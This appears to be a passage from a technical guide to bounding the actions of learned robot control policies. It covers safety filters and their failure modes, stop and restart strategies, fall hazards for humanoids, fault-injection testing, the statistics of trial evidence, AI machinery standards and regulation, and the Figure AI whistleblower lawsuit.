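Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle, provided the two ellipsoids completely enclose the hand and the obstacle. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes. They attribute these mainly to choosing the wrong obstacle, misplacing it or underestimating its size, and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

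A filter that brakes late can fail because of a small sensing error. Suppose a camera places a wall 5 cm too far away and the filter has no safety margin. With α = 10, a tip moving at 0.4 m/s would start to slow 4 cm before the supposed wall, but that point is 1 cm behind the real wall, so the tip hits at full speed. With α = 2, it would hit at 0.1 m/s.

Better perception prevents only some collisions. In one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulated conditions, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced collisions from 22.4% to 18.4%. The filter did not protect the elbow or upper arm, and its constraint did not include the hazard's velocity.

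Another weakness of Park and colleagues' method is that it depends on the policy it is meant to check. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, its attention may also be on that object, and the filter then stops treating the object as an obstacle. The method reduces this risk by treating everything as an obstacle when the attention is unclear, but that doesn't help when the attention is clearly on the wrong object.

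#### The correction confuses the policy

A filter can push the arm into positions that never appeared in the training data. Hu and colleagues saw this when their filter lifted the arm over an obstacle and the policy then behaved erratically. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task in 21.9% of episodes, up from 1.5%.

Römer and colleagues avoid this by changing the arm's speed but not its path. In their sorting task, the braking filter succeeded in 80% of runs and a barrier-function filter in 43%. The advantage is probably smaller with stationary obstacles, since an arm that only brakes along its path can't go around them.

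#### The arm gets stuck

If the target is directly behind an obstacle, the policy may command a motion straight at the obstacle. The nearest permitted command is then to stand still, because a sideways motion would be further from the policy's command. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) study controllers that combine a barrier function with a goal. They prove that such resting points can be stable, meaning a small push doesn't free the robot, even for a simple linear system with one convex obstacle. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to several constraints.

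Wilkinson and colleagues saw a related problem when their policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. A stuck robot has not broken its constraint, but a person may need to free it. Frequent stops may also tempt operators to turn the filter off.

#### No safe command exists

The motors may be too weak to carry out the command the filter calculates. Suppose ERA's outstretched arm is moving a 3,000 kg payload towards a structure at 4 cm/s. With α = 10, the filter would start braking only when the load was 4 mm from its safety margin, and would then command a deceleration of 0.4 m/s². That requires almost 1,300 N at the tip, while the shoulder can provide at most 65 N.

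If the shoulder is limited to 200 Nm, which is below the torque check's threshold, it can slow the load at about 0.006 m/s². The filter then needs an α of no more than 0.16 and has to start braking 26 cm before the margin. Engineers therefore have to choose α for the heaviest payload and the weakest braking, rather than copy a value that worked on a laboratory arm.

A moving obstacle can have the same effect. If a ball approaches the arm at 2 m/s and h is 5 cm, a filter with α = 10 requires the arm to retreat at 1.5 m/s, which is impossible if the arm's top speed is 1 m/s.

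Filters handle this situation differently. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal and Raghunathan's sends the policy's original command and logs the event. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) uses a softened quadratic program that allows constraint violations but penalises them. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also softens its constraints, but it continuously calculates the largest contact force at which the motors could still satisfy them, which could serve as an early warning.

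An engineer who buys or reuses a filter should first find out what it does when its optimisation fails. A filter that passes the original command offers no protection when the danger is greatest. Stopping the robot is usually better, although whether that is safe depends on the robot and its load. *Physical AI* lists a fallback for a failed optimisation among the basic requirements for a filter, along with fresh sensor data and enough time to finish the calculation.

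### Choosing between a filter and a current comparator

ERA's torque check compares one current with one threshold. An engineer can test it by feeding in a known current, list every part that could fail, and estimate how often each fails. A camera-based filter depends on cameras, calibration, an object detector, a model of the arm, a solver and a computer that delivers the result on time. Its mathematical proof applies only when all the inputs are correct.

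In the experiments, the simulated collision rate with a filter was between about a ninth and two fifths of the rate without one. In the earlier example, the policy gave a dangerous command every ten hours, and the check let one through every 10,000 hours. A filter that misses one in nine would let one through roughly every 90 hours. Many of those would cause only light touches, and the benchmarks deliberately place obstacles in awkward positions, but 90 hours is too far short of 10,000 for such a filter to count as one of the independent checks against serious injury.

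A second copy of the filter would not close the gap because it would misinterpret the same image. For digital control systems in nuclear plants, *GURU* describes using different designs as the established defence against software faults that identical copies share. A comparator and a filter are very different kinds of check.

ERA's tracking error checks also complement the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the joints follow the filtered commands closely, and the checks test whether they do. If a joint no longer follows them, the checks can stop it even though the filter's calculation was correct.

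| Hazard | Main protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway motor | Torque check and tracking error checks | They react within milliseconds and need no model of the surroundings |
| Arm moving too fast to hit anyone safely | Fixed speed limit in the drive | It works for every command and every obstacle |
| Elbow or held object hitting something | Filter that covers the whole arm and its load | Joint checks have no data on obstacles |
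| Heavy load moving slowly into a structure | Filter matched to the arm's braking ability | The motors need little current until contact |
| Correct motion with the wrong object | Neither | The motion breaks no physical constraint |

The heavy load is the hardest case, because a collision could do serious damage and only the less reliable kind of check can prevent it. Engineers can make the filter more trustworthy by removing its dependence on the camera. A space station's modules don't move much relative to the arm's base, so their positions can be stored as fixed keep-out zones. A small program on a separate safety processor can then calculate the load's position from the joint angles and apply the barrier condition to each zone. This filter would still fail if the stored positions were wrong, but people can check them before the arm moves. It would also miss a visiting spacecraft or an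 astronaut whose position isn't stored, so the camera-based filter remains useful as an additional layer.

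## Deciding what the robot does after a limit is reached

When a check trips, the robot has to reach a safe state, in which it can do no further harm. ERA does this by cutting power to its motors and applying its brakes, an easy choice given the arm's circumstances. Nothing falls in weightlessness, so the brakes only have to stop the arm and hold it against small disturbances. One end of the arm grips the station, so it can't tip over, and it moves slowly enough to stop within centimetres. It can also usually stay where it stopped while people look for the cause. After Canadarm2's wrist joint malfunctioned in May 2026, almost five weeks passed before astronauts replaced it.

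A robot in a kitchen or warehouse may have none of these advantages, and for some robots stopping is itself dangerous.

### ERA's emergency stop and diagnosis

Once the failed joint has braked itself and the central computer has brought the others to an emergency stop, the operators have to find the cause. According to Bos and Bosman, the arm has a system for failure detection, isolation and recovery. Detection triggers the stop. Isolation means working out which part failed, and recovery means returning the arm to work, for example with a backup part. ERA's developers also wrote diagnosis procedures. *The development of the diagnosis procedures for the European Robotic Arm* (Bos and Oort, 2000) covers that work.

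The checks compare different quantities, so the first one to trip already narrows down the cause:

| First check to trip | What an engineer would suspect |
|---|---|
| Torque check | Runaway, jam, obstacle or faulty current measurement |
| Velocity tracking error check | Fault in the velocity control or the motor's sensor |
| Position tracking error check | Jump in the setpoints, slow drift or faulty output sensor |
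| Watchdog | Stopped processor or stuck program |
| Path deviation check | Wrong geometry data, bent limb or small errors in several joints |

The order in which checks trip matters because one stopped joint can push the arm's tip off its path and trip the path deviation check as well. Without accurate times in the log, an operator might blame the central computer for a joint fault.

An operator also has to distinguish lasting faults from passing ones. If radiation has flipped a bit in a processor's memory, a restart may clear the error, but it won't fix a broken sensor. The operator can run some tests without moving the arm. With the brakes on, for example, the motor's angle divided by 450 should match the joint's output angle, apart from a little twist in the gearbox.

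### When stopping causes harm

Suppose a safety check trips while an arm is pouring boiling water. If the arm freezes, the water keeps flowing, and at 50 ml per second half a litre pours out in ten seconds. The arm should tilt the kettle upright before it stops, which requires a working wrist joint.

A gripper that opens when it loses power drops its load, but one that stays closed keeps squeezing any hand caught inside. The gripper may have no sensor that can tell a hand from a load.

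A limit on grip force can make staying closed acceptable in both cases. Two fingers that each press with a force F hold a mass m by friction if

F ≥ m g / (2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction. With μ = 0.5, a 5 kg load needs 49 N. The ISO/TS 15066 limit for lasting contact with a hand is 140 N. A gripper with a hardware limit of 80 N could therefore hold the load without exceeding the hand's force limit, although narrow fingers might still exceed the pressure limit. The gripper also needs a mechanical release so that a trapped person can get free without waiting for a technician.

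Brakes can also keep an arm pressed against someone. Cutting the power may not help, since a highly geared joint is hard to push even when unpowered. Moving the arm back slightly is more effective. If the contact has a stiffness of 40 N/mm, moving back 3.5 mm removes 140 N of force.

### Choosing a type of stop

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into categories. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, a manual for modular robot arms, describes two. In category 0, the robot immediately cuts power to its motor drives. In category 1, it makes a controlled stop, then cuts the power after 300 milliseconds. *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* adds category 2, in which the drive brings the motor to a stop and holds it in position with the power on, while a monitor checks that it doesn't move.

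These categories don't cover everything a robot might need to do:

| Response | What has to keep working | When to choose it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power off | Brakes, if anything could fall | Runaway joint on a fixed arm | Robot or load falls |
| Controlled stop, then power off | Motor control and speed sensors, briefly | Bad command, but the joints still obey | A faulty joint gets more time to accelerate |
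| Hold under power | Motor control, position sensors and power throughout | Short interruptions in a clear area | The arm keeps pressing on a trapped person |
| Become compliant | Torque control and correct data on the load's weight | A person needs to push the arm away | The arm sinks or rises if the weight is wrong |
| Retreat | Motor control, joint sensors and a clear path | Trapped person, heat or pouring liquid | The arm hits something behind it |
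| Controlled descent | Leg motors, balance sensors and battery | A robot that would fall without power | The robot falls if one of these fails |

The choice between a controlled stop and cutting the power depends first on whether the joints still respond to commands. If a learned policy has commanded a dangerous motion and the joints are healthy, a controlled stop is gentler on the load and the gearboxes. In a runaway, a controlled stop would leave the faulty joint powered for another 300 milliseconds. The 5 kg arm from the earlier examples, accelerating at 20 m/s², would go from 1 m/s to 7 m/s in that time. A separate monitor should therefore track the speed during a controlled stop and cut the power as soon as the arm fails to slow down as expected.

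The safest way for the arm to retreat is usually back along the path it has just travelled. That path was clear a moment ago, but someone may have stepped into it since, so the arm should move slowly and only as far as necessary.

Every sequence also needs a last step that works without the parts used in the earlier steps. On most arms this is the spring-applied brake, but a humanoid may have no equivalent.

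### Robots that fall when they lose power

Agility Robotics unveiled its Digit 5 humanoid in September 2026. It weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If it toppled like a rigid pole, the fall would release

E = m g L / 2 = 129 × 9.81 × 1.81 / 2 ≈ 1,150 J

which is nearly 290 times ERA's limit of 4 J. The head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take about 1.3 seconds, so a person nearby would have little time to move away. A real robot's knees may buckle, which changes the motion, but most of the energy still has to go somewhere.

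A fall can cause further trouble. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a robot that hit a wall while training for a competition in China, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks.

Locking the joints doesn't reliably prevent a fall either. A humanoid standing still on both feet may stay upright, but a walking one has forward momentum. To come to rest, it has to put a foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of about

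d = v √(h / g)

where v is the walking speed and h is the height of the centre of mass. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, d is 30 cm. That is farther forward than the standing foot usually reaches, so the robot has to take another step before it can stop.

Kneeling or sitting down is safer if the robot still has enough working parts. If Digit 5 lowered its centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m in one second, its leg motors would have to absorb about 500 W on average. The 300 milliseconds that RobCo allows its arms would be far too short for that descent. Toppling from its knees would still release about 630 J, but the robot would have a wider, lower base.

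ERA's torque check could cause an accident on a legged robot, because a leg joint that cut its own current at a threshold might make the robot fall. One alternative is to connect the motor's windings to each other after cutting the supply. Many robot motors contain permanent magnets, and connecting their windings makes them resist being turned, so the leg folds more slowly. The resistance weakens at low speed and can't hold the robot up, but it works without a battery or processor.

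Digit 5 can start descending before anything has gone wrong. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision, whereas earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Descending early is sensible because the motors and sensors are probably still working. But Agility describes the mechanism as software-based, and the robot has to detect the person first. Claims Journal also describes legged humanoids as a bigger risk near people than similar wheeled robots.

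### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), for robots with "actively controlled stability". These robots, which may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

Existing standards do not fully cover mobile industrial robots that balance actively. ISO explains in its proposal for the new standard that ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of mobility, while the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial ones. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* also lists dynamic stability among the risks that existing standards overlook.

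By June 2026, ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee draft stage, and ISO had begun consulting on it. Wider comment and voting come after the committee's review. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028. Novanta says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them. The standard may therefore leave engineers much of the choice between kneeling, holding and cutting power.

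The draft applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It doesn't cover household robots, space robots, or robots whose travel an operator controls entirely. A separate Part 2 will cover deploying these robots in a workplace. For service robots outside industry, a revised ISO 13482 has reached the final draft stage, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. A Chinese draft guideline calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

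### Two humanoids that thrashed while hanging from a support

A video that spread in May 2025 shows a humanoid robot hanging from a crane or stand beside two men. The robot suddenly swings its arms and legs, knocks over equipment and forces the men back. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, identifies the robot as an H1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and writes that one of the men regained control by adjusting the support.

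The cause is much less certain. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats a YouTube channel's suggestion that the tether at the robot's head disturbed its balance control, which then reacted as if the robot were falling. Ngo cites preliminary reports of a coding error. One article places the incident at a test site, and the other mentions a possible public event. Unitree had not replied to New Atlas, and the video doesn't establish whether a learned policy was running.

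In a second incident, in July 2025, an H1 belonging to the robot combat company REK thrashed while hanging from a crane until the apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing technicians. Cix Liv of REK explained that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, notes that nobody had independently verified the clip of the incident and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt.

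Liv's explanation is technically plausible. A balance controller corrects a tilt by pushing against the floor. When the feet are in the air, the legs have nothing to push against, so the tilt remains and the controller may command larger and larger movements. A policy trained only with the robot's feet on the ground would also be in an unfamiliar situation.

If that is what happened, ERA's joint checks might not have stopped it:

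| Limit | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tracking error checks | None, as long as the joints followed their commands |
| Torque threshold | Little, because running and landing also need high torque |
| Joint speed limit | Slower thrashing, but only if the limit is below running speed |
| Foot-contact check | Power off soon after the controller starts |
| Minimum distance from people | Fewer people within reach, but no effect on the motion |

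The speed limit is a poor fit because the robot is built to move fast. Ngo gives a record walking speed of 3.3 m/s for one version of the H1. A foot swinging forward moves at roughly twice the walking speed, or 6.6 m/s. If its effective mass were 3 kg, it would have about 65 J of kinetic energy during normal walking.

A foot-contact check is a better match. It would cut power if balance control were on but neither foot had touched the ground for, say, 0.6 seconds. A jump that lasts 0.6 seconds reaches a height of g t²/8 = 44 cm, so ordinary jumps wouldn't trip it. Cutting power would also have been safe, since the crane was holding the robot up. Cutting power to a walking H1 would make it fall, so the safety controller has to detect whether something is supporting the robot.

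Footage that circulated in June 2026 shows another humanoid kicking a child in the stomach at a public show. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) calls the kick accidental and reports that it happened during a martial arts display and that the incident ended well. A joint check finds no fault in a kick that belongs to the routine. A barrier, or a sensor that stopped the routine when someone came within reach, would have addressed the hazard.

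### Restarting after a stop

ERA's operators can find the cause of a stop before they move the arm again. A robot with a learned policy may be expected to resume within seconds, but if the scene hasn't changed, the policy may repeat the command that tripped the check.

An automatic restart is reasonable when a sensor can confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. RobCo's manual, for example, includes a safeguard stop with an optional automatic reset. That option makes sense if a person triggered the stop by entering a marked area, since a sensor can detect that they have left. Sensors can't confirm that the cause of an unexplained torque trip is gone, so that stop should latch, meaning it stays in force until someone deliberately clears it.

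A trip counter offers a compromise by allowing a few automatic restarts before the stop latches. Suppose that one scene in ten makes the policy trip a check on every attempt, and that in the other scenes each attempt has an independent 20% chance of a trip. The probability that the robot is in one of the bad scenes then rises quickly:

| Trips in a row | Probability of a lasting cause |
|---|---|
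| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |

With these numbers, a third automatic restart would almost certainly waste time, and each attempt might cause another impact. The counter should run outside the policy's computer and keep its value when power is lost. It should also count trips per day, since a robot that trips on every second attempt would never reach three trips in a row.

Restarting has a mechanical hazard too. If the policy keeps running while the arm is stopped, its setpoint keeps moving. After one second at 0.4 m/s, the setpoint is 40 cm ahead of the arm, and a controller that imitates a spring of 500 N/m would start with a push of 200 N. Before releasing the brakes, the robot should discard the remaining commands and set each joint's setpoint to its actual position.

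Whoever clears the stop should stand outside the robot's reach, where they can see the whole area it covers. Clearing the stop shouldn't start the robot; that should take a separate command. Clearing stops remotely is harder to do well. If 1,000 robots each trip five times a day and a proper review takes three minutes, the reviews take 250 hours a day, enough work for about 31 people on eight-hour shifts. With fewer reviewers, they may start approving restarts without looking.

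### False trips and looser thresholds

False trips create pressure to loosen the limits. If a robot stops needlessly once every eight hours and encounters a real danger once every 10,000 hours, its operators see 1,250 false trips for each real one. They may reasonably conclude that the check is a nuisance, and raising its threshold stops the false trips immediately.

Better signal processing can sometimes reduce false trips while missing fewer small faults than a higher threshold would. A check that runs 300 times a second makes 8.64 million comparisons in an eight-hour shift. If the normal error follows a bell curve and successive errors are independent, a threshold of four standard deviations causes about 550 false trips per shift. Raising the threshold to six reduces this to one in 59 shifts, but the check then misses more small faults. Keeping it at four and requiring two excessive readings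 in a row gives one false trip in 29 shifts and delays detection by only 3.3 milliseconds. In practice, errors often last several readings, so the improvement would be smaller, and an engineer should measure it on recorded data.

Changing a threshold changes the stopping distance. With a heavy payload, ERA's position tracking error check already uses all of the allowed stopping distance, so loosening it even slightly would let the arm exceed that limit if the faster checks had failed. Anyone authorized to change a threshold should therefore have to repeat the stopping-distance analysis first.

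A milder first response makes false trips easier to tolerate. The robot could slow down at a lower threshold and stop only at a higher one. A false trip at the lower threshold then slows the robot for a second or two, so operators have less reason to raise that threshold. Slowing down early also gives a humanoid time to put down a load before kneeling.

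## Testing the envelope and judging the safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated job in a stated place. For a robot with an action envelope, an engineer can build one in five steps:

1. List the ways the robot could hurt someone or break something, both with all its parts working and with some of them failed.
2. Give each hazard a numerical limit and assign it to a check that enforces the limit.
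3. Inject faults, which means causing failures on purpose, and see whether the check responds.
4. Measure the speed, force or distance the robot reaches before it stops, and compare it with the limit.
5. Write down what is left: hazards that no check covers, conditions nobody tested and results with little margin.

A team should list the hazards before it looks at the checks. If it starts from the checks it already has, it will tend to think of hazards those checks can handle and may miss others, such as the robot picking up a knife.

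### How engineers tested ERA

After their failure analyses, Bos and Bosman simulated a few runaways that they expected to be extreme. They included one with a heavy payload, because its inertia should make the arm swing more, and one at the hand end, because low inertia might let that joint accelerate faster. Any arm needs a similar selection, plus some cases between the extremes, since one of ERA's weaker runaways travelled farther than the strongest.

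Testing the hardware was harder, because ERA can't carry its own weight on Earth. In the uniform-rod model, the outstretched arm's weight would put a torque of about 31,000 Nm on the shoulder, nearly 50 times the 650 Nm its motor can produce in a failure. The engineers therefore floated the arm on a flat floor, using two arrangements that Cruijssen and colleagues describe. For basic functions such as grappling, a simple derrick with an air pad supported the arm near its tip. For precise measurements, the tip rested on a small flat disc on top of a moving carriage, which the engineers controlled with lasers. The disc acted as a second flat floor, presumably to minimize how much the carriage's motion disturbed the arm.

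A flat floor permits motion in only one plane. ERA's three pitch joints turn in that plane, but its four yaw and roll joints would lift the arm off the floor or twist it. The engineers qualified three-dimensional motion by combining the floor tests with simulations, so much of the safety case depends on how well the simulation matches the arm. To check this, they planned to jolt the real arm with its brakes on and measure how it swung. That would test how the simulation represents the arm's flexibility, but not how it represents a runaway motor.

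The floor tests covered free motion, motion near a target and motion in contact, at full speed, with and without a payload. They also included the emergency stops, which stayed well within the 15 cm limit.

Most of ERA's test models lacked the complete redundancy of the flight arm, so the final electrical tests had to use the flight arm. This matters to anyone planning a smaller campaign, because a prototype with one safety channel can't show what happens when the first of two channels fails.

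In the launch tests, the engineers shook the arm gently in its launch position to find how it vibrated, and then shook it hard. Under the hard shaking, small gaps let the arm hammer against its supports, and the vibration patterns from the gentle test no longer applied. For the same reason, an engineer shouldn't test a robot's stops at quarter speed and scale up the results.

### Injecting faults

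Bos and Bosman simulated their faults. On a small arm inside a cage, an engineer can cause many of them for real:

| Fault | How to cause it | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Joint processor freezes at high torque | Halt it with a debugging tool while the motor is driving | Cut torque through the current check or watchdog |
| Speed sensor reads half the true speed | Put a device in the cable that alters the signal | Trip when the two position sensors disagree |
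| Data link fails | Pull the cable during a fast motion | Stop within the stated distance |
| Brake does not close | Hold it open on a test stand | Report the fault and refuse to restart |
| Payload entered wrongly | Load 3 kg and enter 0.3 kg | Stay within the limit for the heaviest load |

A failed check usually goes unnoticed until the robot needs it. To test for two failures, the engineer should therefore disable one check, then cause the runaway, and repeat this for each check.

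The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty faults form 190 pairs, and testing each pair in five postures with three payloads takes 2,850 runs. At one run a minute, an automated test rig would need about 48 hours. Pairs that could wreck the arm should go into the simulation first.

The measuring instruments shouldn't share parts with the robot. If a faulty speed sensor keeps the safety check from detecting a runaway, a test log that uses the same sensor will miss it too. An outside motion-tracking system can record the speed, and a load cell behind a spring can stand in for a body part. ISO/PAS 5672 describes methods for measuring the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person.

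A stop can also be longer than the longest of ten test stops. If an engineer repeats a stop 59 times under the same conditions, they can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such stops are no longer than the longest one measured. The number 59 comes from 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. A limit meant to protect people needs extra margin, because the remaining 5% could be much longer.

### Sending the worst commands the interface allows

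An action envelope has to hold for every command, so the policy's usual behaviour is a poor test of it. A better method is to replace the policy with a program that can send anything the interface accepts. The program should try at least the following.

**Full-speed reversals** load the gearbox and can make the arm swing. Suppose a controller imitates a spring of 500 N/m on an arm with an effective mass of 5 kg. The arm's natural frequency is about 1.6 swings a second. If the program moves the setpoint 5 cm to each side at this rate, the setpoint never exceeds 0.5 m/s. But with only a tenth of the damping needed to prevent swinging, and no cap on the spring's force, the tip would build up to 2.5 m/s. A limit on measured speed would catch this, but a limit on commanded speed would not.

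The test program should drive the arm smoothly into a load cell from many postures, with the joints working together. For example, if an arm has two 0.4 m links and its elbow is bent by 45 degrees, an elbow limited to 20 Nm can push the hand outwards with 131 N. If the shoulder also applies its maximum of 40 Nm in the worst direction, the force rises to 267 N, so testing one joint at a time would miss about half of it.

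**Frozen commands.** The policy's computer may send the same command over and over. If the interface takes positions, the arm soon comes to rest, but if it takes velocities, the arm keeps moving until something stops it. A watchdog that only checks whether messages arrive won't detect this fault, so each message needs a counter or a time stamp.

A congested network may delay ten setpoints for half a second and then deliver them together. If a joint executes them all in 50 milliseconds, it attempts to move at ten times the intended speed.

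The program should send malformed commands, including missing values, infinite values, and angles in degrees where the joint expects radians, which makes those angles about 57 times too large.

An optimiser can search a simulation for the command sequences that produce the most energy or force, and the engineer can then run the worst few on the real arm. The search can't prove that nothing worse exists. That proof requires a calculated bound, such as the sum of each joint's speed multiplied by its distance from the tip. The search then tests whether the bound's assumptions hold.

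These tests remain valid when the developers retrain the policy, because the tests did not use it. They need repeating after a change to the gripper, the heaviest payload, a threshold or the joint firmware.

### What clean trials of the policy can prove

Developers often offer a long run without accidents as evidence of safety. If each trial has an independent probability p of a dangerous failure, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

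(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A robot that performs 1,000 tasks a day could therefore complete 3,000 trials without failure and still fail dangerously once a day. One robot would have to run for about 340 years without failure to support a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper end of performance level d for a drive's safety functions. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need about four months of continuous work with the policy unchanged.

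Assuming that trials are independent is usually too generous. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports Figure's September 2026 claim that Helix 2.5, a newer version of its model, had completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes where it had not trained. It doesn't report whether any of the trials involved a dangerous motion. If none did, and the 420 trials were independent, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous motions would be 1 in 140 trials. But if the danger depends mostly on features of the home, such as a glass door that the cameras misread, the effective sample size is closer to 30, and as many as one home in ten could be dangerous.

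The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, and retraining the policy starts the count again.

Policy trials are more useful when combined with tests of the checks. If no check trips in 3,000 policy trials, this suggests that the policy needs stopping in at most 1 trial in 1,000. If the check then works in each of 3,000 deliberate tests, this suggests that it fails at most once in 1,000 trips. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most one unstopped event in a million trials, with at least 90% confidence. Testing a check 3,000 times at one trip a minute takes 50 hours, far less time than running three million policy trials.

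Multiplying the failure probabilities of the policy and the check is valid only if their failures are independent. A current comparator nearly meets this condition, but a camera-based filter doesn't, because glare that causes errors in the policy may also cause errors in the filter.

### What the rules ask of learned components

Rules on AI in machinery depend on whether the learned component performs a safety function or only moves a robot that a conventional safety function keeps within limits. An engineer can tell which applies by imagining that the network gives its worst possible output. If the protection would still work, a conventional function bounds the network; otherwise, the network is part of the safety function.

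When an arm's drives enforce a fixed speed limit, they bound the policy that moves it. But a network that detects hands in a camera image and signals the drives to slow down performs a safety function, even if it never commands a motion. The 3/n problem applies again to that network, because its errors can cause an injury.

In humanoids, the learned controller is harder to separate from the safety system. If a robot has to kneel safely after a fault and a learned controller does the balancing, that controller performs a safety function during the descent. The robot could still fall on a person even if its joint speeds stayed within limits.

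The main guidance on this distinction is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI-controlled machine, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. The certification company Nemko explains that the report sets no mandatory requirements, so an engineer can use it to organise a safety case but can't claim compliance with it as they could with a standard.

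ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor in several parts, is meant to supply requirements. Part 1 deals with the same three uses of AI and works alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from DIN, the German standards body. BSI, the British standards body, says Part 1 also includes details specific to machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will contain examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

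For an industrial arm, ISO 10218:2025 remains the starting point. It replaces the 2011 edition's blanket default with requirements for individual safety functions, such as stopping and limiting speed. These requirements apply to the function, so they are the same whether an engineer wrote the robot's motion program or a network learned it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its treatment of AI follows the same division:

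| Role of the learned component | Main consequence under the regulation |
|---|---|
| Performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" | An outside body has to assess it before sale |
| Moves the machine within conventional limits | The manufacturer can usually assess an ordinary robot arm itself |

The regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings in a way that creates a hazard, including during learning. A fixed limit that the policy's computer can't raise is a direct way to meet this requirement.

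It is less clear how "self-evolving" applies to a network whose weights the developer freezes before sale. Freezing stops the network from changing, but engineers still can't inspect its responses one by one. A manufacturer that uses such a network to detect people would be wise to ask an assessment body early, since an unfavourable answer could force a redesign.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, centres on whether a company may weaken a safety plan after presenting it. He filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

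Gruendel says Figure dismissed him days after his most direct written safety complaints. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he alleges that he warned executives the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also says that Figure asked him to present a safety road map to two prospective investors, who then funded the company, and that the plan was "gutted" the same month the investment round closed.

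The article *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists further allegations from the complaint:

- In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain.
- A malfunctioning robot struck a steel refrigerator, narrowly missed an employee and left a gash about 6 mm deep.
- A robot came within two feet (61 cm) of kicking someone in the head.
- Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance.
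- Employees stood near the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and called his claims "falsehoods" that it would discredit in court. Gruendel says that Figure attributed his dismissal at the time to a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a positive review weeks earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported on 6 December 2026 that no trial had tested any of the claims.

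If the reported impact force of twenty times the pain threshold is correct and the contact behaves like a spring, the impact had 400 times the energy of one at the threshold. The robot would have to hit at less than a twentieth of the speed to stay below the threshold. The published accounts don't give the speed, the body part or the shape of the robot's hand, so outsiders can't tell whether the test represents a likely accident or an extreme one.

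Whatever the court decides, a reviewer can ask any manufacturer for the records needed to assess such allegations: the test data and each change to the safety plan, with the reason for it and who approved it. When somebody removes a check, the hazards it covered should go back on the list of open gaps until another check covers them.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory installs a learned policy on a fixed arm that moves small sealed boxes from bins to a tray. The heaviest box weighs 1 kg. The arm has an effective mass of 5 kg including the box, its motors can push with 100 N at the tip, and a person refills the bins by hand. A screen keeps the person's head away, so the 0.49 J limit for blunt contact with a hand applies, which limits the arm's speed to 0.44 m/s.

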